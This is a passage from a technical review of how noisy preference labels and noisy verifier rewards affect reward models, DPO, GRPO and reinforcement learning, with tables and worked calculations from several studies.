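Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used much less data, between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs per task. They flipped 0% to 40% of the labels and used the learned reward to train a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. They compared their own method, SARA, with a standard baseline, the Preference Transformer, which is a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

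SARA ignores which clip was paired with which. It puts all the chosen clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, and trains a network to tell the two sets apart. The reward is the cosine similarity between the agent's behaviour and a summary of the chosen set, so it lies between −1 and 1. A mislabelled clip has little effect on the summary if the set is large and most of the other clips are labelled correctly.

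The table averages results over two datasets each for a hopping robot, a walking robot and a robot arm in a kitchen, with eight runs per dataset. Correlation measures how closely the learned reward for each step tracks the true one.

| Labels flipped | Standard model: return | Standard model: correlation | SARA: return | SARA: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 0.17 | 77.8 | 0.49 |
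| 10% | 77.0 | 0.08 | 78.0 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 0.01 | 77.7 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 61.2 | −0.08 | 70.7 | 0.20 |

For the standard model, flipping 10% of the labels made no difference to the average return, while flipping 20% lowered it by about ten points. Results on individual datasets were much more erratic. On one of the hopping datasets, the return went from 74 to 86, then to 50 and then to 59 as the flip rate rose, so someone who tested only that dataset could have concluded that a few wrong labels help. The standard deviations between runs on that dataset were 8 to 26 points.

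The correlation between the learned and true rewards fell at lower flip rates than the returns did. With 20% of labels flipped, the standard model's reward was almost uncorrelated with the true reward on average, yet the policies still scored 67. The gap was clearest on a walking dataset with many expert episodes, where flipping 20% of the labels cut the correlation from 0.50 to 0.11 but left the return at 109. Even at 40% flips, when the correlation was slightly negative, the return was 94. A policy that learns from recorded expert behaviour can probably do well with almost any reward, so returns on such data are weak evidence of the reward model's quality.

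SARA's advantage may come from its use of whole sets or from its bounded cosine reward. Rajaram and colleagues tested a version that encodes each clip separately and learns a Bradley–Terry reward from the encodings. With 10% of labels flipped, this version scored 65 on the hopping dataset that gave erratic results, while the full method scored 84. On the expert walking data, the two scored about the same. Because this version removes both the sets and the cosine reward, the test can't separate their effects.

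### The same error rate, different damage

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compared several kinds of error at roughly the same overall rate, about 25%. The method has no reward model, so a wrong label acts on the policy directly. Eight episodes start from the same state. At each time step, a simulated annotator compares every pair of episodes still running and says which one goes better from that moment on. The credit for an action is

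credit = (wins − losses) / number of opponents,

which lies between −1 and 1. PPO then uses this number in place of its usual estimate of how much better an action was than expected.

An optional critic, also trained on the comparisons, corrects for luck. If one lander is already upright above the pad and another is tumbling, the first will usually win whatever it does next, and the plain credit rewards all its actions. The critic learns a score V for each state with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair of episodes i and j, the method subtracts the result that the states alone predict,

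2σ(V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ)) − 1.

The correction does not depend on the chosen action, so it reduces the variance of the update without changing its average. This requires training the critic on earlier batches, because a critic trained on the current labels would already contain information about the action.

The table shows the results on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Each figure is the average return over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

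| Type of error | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent flips | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Errors concentrated near ties | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Bias towards the option shown first | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
| First option when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

Independent flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones. An episode better than all seven others should have a credit of 1. With a 25% flip rate, its credit averages 0.5 and varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.33. Yu proves that, in general, flips at rate η multiply the average update by 1 − 2η but don't reduce the noise in each label.

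Labelling errors do less harm when they are confined to near ties. Ranking two good landings in the wrong order hardly matters, but preferring a crash to a landing teaches the policy to crash. Suppose half of all pairs differ by 1 point of return and the other half by 100. If 25% of labels are flipped independently, the preferred episode falls short of the better one by an average of 12.6 points per comparison. If the annotator instead guesses at random on the close pairs and is always right about the others, the overall error rate is still 25%, but the average shortfall is 0.25 points, about a fiftieth as much.

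Position bias does little harm because the order in which the annotator sees the episodes doesn't depend on the actions in them. The bias therefore favours good and bad actions equally often and cancels on average.

The critic's success with independent flips fits this account, though the theory does not predict how much the critic helps. Suppose an episode is in a clearly better state than its seven opponents. With 25% flips, its actions receive an average credit of 0.5 from the state alone. A critic trained on the same flipped labels learns that the better state wins 75% of the time, predicts 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and removes exactly that amount. Averaging over seven opponents reduces the remaining noise, which comes from the flips themselves.

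Random flips do not always need such a remedy. In a much simpler task, a single choice among five options, the method without a critic found the best option in all 20 runs despite a 30% flip rate. The wide interval around 70 on LunarLander also means that results varied greatly between runs.

The pattern was less clear on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upwards and returns closer to zero are better. Using the critic, the return was −86 with clean labels, −89 with errors near ties and −101 with independent flips. A bias towards the first option lowered it to −142, and choosing the first option when unsure lowered it to −177. One run in ten failed under the first bias and two in ten under the second. A bias that cancels on average can still add enough variance to make some runs fail.

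### When errors on close pairs do matter

The LunarLander result depends on having clear comparisons with correct labels. Yu also trained policies with a real language-model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on a version of LunarLander where the craft must finish on the left half of the pad. The judge read text descriptions of the episodes and ranked them every 20 steps. Although it preferred the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs before training, all five runs in the first trial crashed in every episode.

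The 98% figure applied to comparisons that an untrained policy almost never produces, because nearly every pair early in training consists of two crashes. The descriptions also left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. Adding these details raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%. All five runs then learned to finish on the left, but they landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% for policies trained on error-free comparisons at the same intervals.

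Yu links the remaining gap to nearly tied crashes, on which the judge was right only 53% of the time. That is plausible, because a policy that only crashes has to learn from small differences between crashes. But the judge was also right only 78% of the time on clearly different crashes, where errors do more harm, and these runs had no critic. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

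Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) add a second complication in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared uniform flips with errors that depend on the pair, using simulated robots and five runs per setting. The table shows returns for PEBBLE, which has no mechanism for detecting wrong labels. Under "similar clips", the teacher errs more often when the two clips look alike. Under "uncertain pairs", the teacher mislabels the pairs whose clips the current reward model scores most similarly.

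| Robot | Errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Uniform | 864 | 563 | 535 | 127 |
| Walker | Similar clips | 893 | 593 | 361 | 94 |
| Walker | Uncertain pairs | 794 | 628 | 280 | 226 |
| HalfCheetah | Uniform | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| HalfCheetah | Similar clips | 435 | 539 | 399 | 231 |
| HalfCheetah | Uncertain pairs | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |

All three error types became very damaging at high rates, and none was consistently the worst. The standard deviations across runs are mostly between 50 and 300, so many of the differences within a column may be due to chance.

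Errors on uncertain pairs differ in two ways from the near-tie errors that did no harm on LunarLander. First, the scores are close according to the learned reward, and a reward model trained on few labels may give nearly equal scores to a clip of walking and a clip of falling. Second, the teacher mislabels every pair in the chosen group, whereas Yu's proof requires the annotator to be right more often than wrong on every pair that is not a tie. When all the labels in a group are wrong, more data on that group makes the learned order worse.

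Errors on uncertain pairs do the most damage to methods that try to filter out wrong labels. RIME, the main method that Li and colleagues tested, keeps labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. If the model gives two clips nearly equal scores, neither label strongly contradicts its prediction, so a wrong label passes the filter. On three robot-arm tasks at four error rates, errors on uncertain pairs led to lower returns than uniform flips in all 12 cases with RIME, but in only 5 of 12 with PEBBLE. On HalfCheetah with 40% errors, RIME's return was 309 with uniform flips and 2 with errors on uncertain pairs.

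Li and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, as the teacher for balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest version chose the wrong image 46% of the time, mostly when the two poles leaned at similar angles. A policy trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers flipped the same share of labels at random. A larger version erred on 7% of pairs, and in that case random flips did less harm, with a return of −22 compared with −158 for the model's own errors. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so the second comparison is weak. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, no version produced a policy that solved it. Some of the errors in that task were on clear-cut pairs, because the model sometimes failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal.

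### Language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise affects DPO on two tasks, summarising posts and answering users. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used it to label pairs of responses from a much smaller language model and, after training, to measure how often the trained policy beat the starting one. This design allows a condition with no label noise, which experiments with human labels lack.

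They corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula with an adjustable temperature, or by adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. They could produce any average rate of wrong labels up to 50% by raising the temperature or the size of the score errors.

Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the starting one more than half the time at an error rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the policy slightly worse.

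A simple explanation for this curve is that flips reduce the effective number of labels. For close pairs, a dataset with flip rate η is worth about as much as a clean dataset with (1 − 2η)² times as many labels. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 30% divides the effective number of labels by about 6. Going from 30% to 40% divides it by another 4, as does going from 40% to 45%. If quality grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, it will fall slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate rises.

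The kind of error made no significant difference in these tests, which seems to conflict with the LunarLander results. But the kinds necessarily become similar at high error rates. If an annotator is never worse than a coin toss on any pair, an average error rate of 45% means that at most a fifth of the pairs can have an error rate of 25% or less. At an average of 25%, up to half of the pairs could be free of errors.

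At lower rates, the choice of pairs probably matters more. Both responses came from the same language model, so they were often close in quality. This closeness is why, in the noise settings of Gao and colleagues, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly (a temperature of 1) still disagree with the judge's own ranking on 20% to 25% of the summaries and 25% to 30% of the dialogues. When most pairs are close calls, random flips also fall mostly on close calls. A dataset that compared excellent answers with harmful ones would better test whether the type of error matters.

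Stronger regularisation through a larger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes increased it. Regularising with more dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, made the results significantly worse. Removing pairs on which the labeller was not confident helped with some types of error.

Experiments that flip human labels start from an unknown error rate. If 20% of the original labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 40% at random, the total error rate is 0.2 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 44%, rather than 60%, because some flips correct earlier mistakes. Flipping 20% gives 32%. Because the "clean" baseline already contains wrong labels, the added flips look less harmful than they would be on perfect data. This may be one reason why 40% added flips lowered DPO's score by only about five points in the tests of Nishimori and colleagues.

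### Accuracy, scale and the quality of the policy

Studies measure the harm from wrong labels in at least three ways, which can give different results. They most often judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high even if wrong labels have greatly shrunk the differences in reward.

This measure is fair only if the test labels are correct. If a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly and 20% of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Part of an apparent decline in accuracy can therefore come from wrong test labels rather than from training.

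Wrong labels also shrink the scale of the learned reward. A flip rate of 10% compresses a true reward gap of 4 to 2.05. With β = 1 and two responses that start out equally likely, the trained policy then prefers the better one by odds of about 8 to 1, when the true reward would give 55 to 1. Lowering β to 0.51 would restore the original odds for this pair. When an experiment keeps β fixed, some of the measured damage from wrong labels is therefore only a change of scale. The compression may also help explain why a larger KL penalty didn't help Gao and colleagues, since flipped labels already keep the policy closer to its starting point.

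An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy either. In Yu's HalfCheetah experiments with error-free labels, a reward model ordered 99% of the comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it reached a return of 2,371, compared with 4,488 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A learned reward has errors even when every label is correct, and wrong labels add to them. On LunarLander, a reward model trained on correct labels agreed with only about 70% of the comparisons, and the policy scored 205, compared with 262 for direct comparisons.

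In another test on HalfCheetah, Yu let a learned model alone decide the credit for each action. The policy improved faster than any other for about 1.2 million steps and then deteriorated, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 67%. That accuracy was measured on comparisons between states, so it did not reflect the mistakes about actions that the policy was exploiting. The policy's final score was 798, against 2,196 for the version that kept the annotator's comparison and used the learned model only as a correction.

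Ibarz and colleagues saw a related effect with wrong labels. During training, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Annotators kept labelling new clips, so later comparisons could correct the reward model. When the researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent, the score in three games fell much further and did not recover. A fixed dataset also rules out later corrections, and a wrong label that rewards an unusual behaviour may not affect test accuracy until the policy produces that behaviour.

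### Why the studies disagree

Dataset size explains much of the disagreement. The table multiplies the number of comparisons in four experiments by (1 − 2η)² to estimate how many clean labels would carry about as much information. The last column is based on the assumption that Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training posts for summarisation, with four pairs each.

| Flip rate | Rajaram and colleagues, largest datasets | Li and colleagues, Walker | Ibarz and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, summaries |
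|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,000 | 6,800 | 372,000 |
| 10% | 320 | 640 | 4,400 | 238,000 |
| 20% | 180 | 360 | 2,400 | 134,000 |
| 30% | 80 | 160 | 1,100 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 | 270 | 15,000 |

A robot that learns from 40 effective comparisons is likely to fail, but 15,000 may still be enough to improve a language model. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume close pairs and independent label flips, and because a walking robot needs to learn a much simpler reward than a summariser does.

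Repeated passes over the data give a network more opportunity to memorise wrong labels. On the first pass, correct labels on similar pairs can offset the effect of a flipped label. After many passes, a large network can fit each pair separately, including the flipped ones. This may be why 40% flips did so much damage in Nishimori and colleagues' easy test with handwritten digits, where the networks made 100 passes.

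The Atari reward model was trained on each label far more often than that. Before the main training began, Ibarz and colleagues fitted it to 50,000 batches of 16 pairs from an initial set of 500, about a third of which they kept for validation. Each training pair was therefore used about 2,500 times. Later, with the full 6,800 labels, each round of training still made about 23 passes over them. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games, which suggests that the regularisation worked, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test label errors without it.

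Whether the reward is bounded does not explain the pattern across studies. The credit in Yu's method stays between −1 and 1, yet independent label flips still ruined many of the LunarLander runs. Lee and colleagues bounded the reward with a tanh and often saw poor results with 10% errors. SARA's bounded reward performed well with 20% errors, and so did the unbounded Atari reward with 5% to 10%. The tasks and algorithms differ too much for this to be a fair test of bounding. But a bound only limits the size of a reward, and in Yu's experiment the damage came from rewards with the wrong sign. When every win counts as +1 and every loss as −1, a flipped label on a crash and a safe landing has no more weight than one on two similar landings, but it still pushes the policy towards the crash.

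## How does reinforcement learning cope when the reward signal itself is noisy?

Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward don't change which policy earns the most reward, as long as correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones. But they slow learning, especially on hard tasks, and with a KL penalty or a limited training budget they also make the final policy worse. Errors that recur whenever the same answer comes up are harder to deal with. Much of the dispute over how much noise language models tolerate comes from treating these repeated errors like random noise.

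### Why the best policy stays the best

Training on verifier rewards needs no comparisons or reward model. A program checks each answer against a key or runs it against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is the simplest bounded reward. No single error can exceed 1, but errors can still be frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

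Let u be the probability that a wrong answer passes and v the probability that a correct answer fails. If nothing else about the answer affects these probabilities, a wrong answer earns u on average and a correct one earns 1 − v. With r as the true reward, 0 or 1, both cases fit one formula:

average recorded reward = u + J · r, where J = 1 − u − v.

If the reward signal mislabels 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a policy that is right with probability p earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.6p, so its reward rises with its accuracy. This holds whenever the two error rates, u and v, sum to less than 1, so that J = 1 − u − v is positive. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average than right ones. Flipped comparisons change a win rate in the same way, except that the two error rates are always equal.

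The formula works because the true reward has only two values, and a straight line always fits two points. With three values, noise can change the order of the average rewards. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the checker's only error is to record a 1 as a 0 in 60% of cases. The best outcome then receives an average reward of 0.4, less than the middle outcome's 0.5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models noise in continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals, and notes that such noise can change which policy is best.

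### Why hard tasks lose the most

In GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward standardised within the group of attempts at the same task. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the group is large. With clean rewards, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the reward is wrong for 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the mean rises to 0.26 and the standard deviation to 0.44. A correct answer now receives an average reward of 0.8, so its expected advantage is 0.54/0.44 ≈ 1.23.

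| Attempts that succeed | Advantage of a correct answer, clean | With 20% errors each way | Share of passes that are wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.23 | 69% |
| 1% | 9.95 | 1.47 | 96% |

With clean rewards, GRPO gives a rare success a very large advantage, but false passes remove most of it because they outnumber the real successes. On an easy task, where nine in ten attempts succeed, noise shrinks the penalty for a wrong answer by the same proportion, from −3 to −1.23, but the policy has less left to learn there.

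On hard tasks, false passes do more damage than false fails. At a 10% success rate, the advantage drops to 1.08 if 40% of wrong answers pass and no correct ones fail, compared with 2.27 if 40% of correct answers fail and no wrong ones pass. J is 0.6 in both cases. A coding experiment described by Gupta and Joshi is consistent with this. At J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 on clean rewards.

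Noise also causes updates when there should be none. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, a clean verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. With a 20% false-pass rate, at least one of them passes 83% of the time. If exactly one passes, its advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65, even though the reward is at most 1. These updates favour no particular wrong answer on average, but they make training less steady.

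This may explain a result that Gupta and Joshi report from Plesner and colleagues. Flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Equal rewards within a group stay equal when the whole group is flipped.

### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether noise only delays learning or also changes where it ends. They treat each prompt as a choice between good and bad answers and track the share of bad answers under GRPO. The expected advantage of a good answer minus that of a bad one equals J divided by the standard deviation of the recorded reward. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts, and if J is negative, it grows until bad answers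 take over. In their model, noise therefore changes only the speed of learning if J is positive and the policy sometimes finds a correct answer.

The delay can be long. With false fails, the bad share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Without them, it falls in proportion to 1/t². Cutting the bad share by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 100 times as many steps with false fails, but only about 10 times as many without them. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the test results, and accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisier runs ended with lower accuracy.

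The analysis also leaves out the KL penalty. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, include it and prove that noise then lowers the accuracy at which training settles. If the starting policy is right 10% of the time and the penalty's weight β is 1, their formula gives a final accuracy of 45% with clean rewards, but 28% when 20% of right answers are marked wrong and 20% of wrong answers are marked right. Accuracy falls because noise weakens the reward signal while β stays fixed, and lowering β to 0.6 restores the 45%.

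In experiments, random errors in the reward mostly delay learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, with new problems at every step. They marked 20% or 50% of wrong answers as correct, or the same shares of correct answers as wrong. Training took longer but usually ended close to the result without errors, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo finished lower when half its correct answers were marked wrong.

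### Inverting the known error rates

A designer who knows u and v can correct the reward so that its average equals the true one. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, call the result a surrogate reward. For a pass-or-fail verifier it is

(1 − u)/J for a pass, and −u/J for a fail.

If 20% of correct answers are recorded as fails and 20% of wrong answers as passes, the method assigns a reward of 1.33 to a recorded pass and −0.33 to a recorded fail. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0. For rewards with more than two levels, the method inverts a matrix that gives the probability of recording each true level as each possible level.

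The correction increases the noise along with the signal. For a given answer, the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.44, and with a 40% error rate in each direction it would be 6. Wang, Liu and Li prove that learning takes at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as with clean rewards, the same factor as for flipped labels on close comparisons. The surrogate is a linear function of the recorded reward, so it restores the scale and the zero point but adds no information.

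The zero point matters when episodes can end early, as with the walking robot that scored higher by falling. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. Wang, Liu and Li changed some of these rewards to −1. If more than half change, the average reward per step is negative, so the best policy is to drop the pole early, even though J is positive. This may be why five algorithms averaged 12 to 57 points out of 200 at a high noise level, compared with 87 to 195 with surrogate rewards.

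The results on Atari games were less consistent. When the error rates were known, surrogate rewards raised the combined score on five games by 70% at low noise and 120% at higher noise, but the score on the game Alien fell slightly at low noise.

The error rates are often unknown. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them by taking a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation. This works if errors in the repeated rewards are independent. A program that compares answers with a key gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so this method would miss its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record can be insufficient to tell which answers are correct. The designer needs some outside check, such as a sample of answers marked by hand.

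### Peer rewards

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't require estimating the error rates. It uses a "peer reward", which is the recorded reward minus a weight ξ times another recorded reward, drawn at random from other situations and actions. The subtracted term has the same average for every action, so the peer reward still averages J times the true reward plus a constant.

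The recorded reward already has this form, so the subtraction only changes the constant and adds variance. The table assumes a 20% error rate in each direction and that half of all recorded rewards are passes.

| Reward | Lead of a correct answer | Standard deviation for a given answer | Standard deviation divided by lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Surrogate | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
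| Peer, ξ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Peer, ξ = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Peer rewards nevertheless did well on CartPole with ξ = 0.2. With 40% of rewards flipped in each direction, the agent averaged 192, compared with 186 using the recorded reward and 179 using the surrogate. These differences are within the variation across ten runs, but the agent also learned faster with peer rewards. With 10% flipped, it learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, so removing noise can't be the whole explanation. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the subtraction may encourage exploration or give the reward a more convenient scale.

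### Correcting GRPO

Surrogate rewards have no effect in ordinary GRPO, because GRPO standardises rewards, which cancels any positive linear change. El Mansouri and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With 20% false passes and 10% false fails, accuracy was 75.7% without surrogate rewards and 75.4% with them, compared with 78.4% on clean rewards.

They therefore replace the standard deviation with Z, an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. Z is the variance of the surrogate rewards minus the variance that the flips are expected to add. This change raised accuracy to 77.9%. Z is correct on average but varies widely in small groups. With a 30% error rate in each direction and one pass among five attempts, Z is slightly negative, and dividing by it would reverse the update.

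The other version uses Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| False passes, false fails | Qwen | Qwen, corrected | Llama | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
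| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Here the correction only divides every advantage by J. Multiplying β by J and raising the learning rate to match would have the same effect, so tuning those two settings might have recovered much of the loss without estimating the error rates. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate. In two rows, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, but they used a single random seed, so it could also be due to chance.

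The method also helped with real reward models, whose scores were converted to passes and fails. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of correct ones. Correcting for these error rates raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in the tests. Gains on coding tasks were at most 1.5 points.

### How much noise do language models tolerate?

Two reports from 2025 suggested that language models can learn despite very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards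 raised it by 29.1. Training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong also produced a large gain.

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang challenged these conclusions in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They checked the supposedly wrong answer keys with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual samples. At least 16.4% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the original checker had missed an equivalent form. Removing these left 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong answers the model itself had given earlier.

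Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of correct and wrong answer keys. Average accuracy on five maths tests was 1.5 points below the clean result with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points below with 100%. They conclude that there is no "safe" noise threshold. The steady decline is stronger evidence for this than the 1.5-point drop, because a single accuracy figure on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points.

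Training entirely on wrong answer keys did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box, so the improvement over the untrained model probably came from learning the format. Replacing the keys with random whole numbers left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

Changing the algorithm did not help much when 50% of the answer keys were wrong. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to GRPO, including a noise correction that they supplied with the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data, about the same as GRPO trained on the noisy data.

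The most realistic test used human mistakes. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected versions.

### What differs between the studies

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by separating random flips from wrong answer keys that match the model's own errors. The corrections above assume the same error rate for every correct answer, and likewise for every wrong one. With a wrong key, the correct answer always fails and one particular mistake always passes. If the model already tends to make that mistake, training reinforces it. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average training reward was 149% higher on wrong keys than on correct ones, because the model reproduced its own mistakes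 more easily than it produced the right answers.

The measured drops in score are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, and making 50% of the answer keys wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by a little over 3. Lv and colleagues present a drop of this size as robustness, while Zhu and Kang present it as damage. The two studies also used different models and training algorithms.

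A wrong key distorts the reward less than a reversal does when the same fraction of questions is affected. When the rewards on a question are reversed, every wrong answer passes, so J is −1. With a wrong key, only wrong answers that match the key pass, so J is −m, where m is the share of wrong answers that match. When half the questions are affected, the average J is 0 under reversal and (1 − m)/2 with wrong keys. This fits the finding that Lv and colleagues' model stopped learning at 50% reversals, while Zhu and Kang's still learned with 50% wrong keys.

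If 16.4% of the keys in the dataset described as entirely wrong are correct, the same calculation gives an average J of 0.164 − 0.836m. This is positive as long as fewer than about one in five wrong answers match the key, in which case the model could have learned some mathematics from the dataset.

Tolerance to noise also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, and at that value the theory predicts only slower learning.

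The gains from random rewards need a different explanation, because J is zero and there were no answer keys to contaminate. These gains were small or absent in Llama and OLMo2 models, and mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths test. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations, including that clipping in the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. Another is that stronger models improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to clipping, since some models outside the Qwen family gained too.

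The third is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

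## Which errors does a bounded reward fail to remove?

A bound limits how far an extreme score can shift the policy. It does not change the order of the responses, so it can't correct a mistake that most labellers make. It can also introduce errors, because it shrinks real differences between responses and depends on how accurately the reference response is scored.

### What a bound guarantees

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β). This follows from the closed form, where exp(r/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z(x) is at least 1. The same limit holds for any group of responses, such as all replies that contain an insult. For rewards between 0 and R, the factor is e^(R/β). *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) also relies on this limit.

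The factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the starting policy gives a response once in a million attempts, its final share is at most 0.0007% at β = 0.5 and 2.2% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so the bound no longer limits that response's share.

PAR has a tighter limit. The starting policy beats its own samples half the time, so its average reward is ½ and Z(x) is at least e^(1/(2β)). At β = 0.1, this reduces the largest factor from 22,000 to 148. But at the KL weight of 0.005 in Fu and colleagues' main runs, the largest factor is still about 10⁴³.

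These limits apply to the total reward for a response or an episode, so a bound on each step guarantees much less than a bound on the total. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. At β = 1, training raises the chance of the rewarded action from 50% to 73% at each step. A run of 100 rewarded actions then becomes about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as likely, although the limit for a single step is a factor of 2.7.

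### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

Without a bound on the reward, a KL penalty may fail to limit the effect of extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

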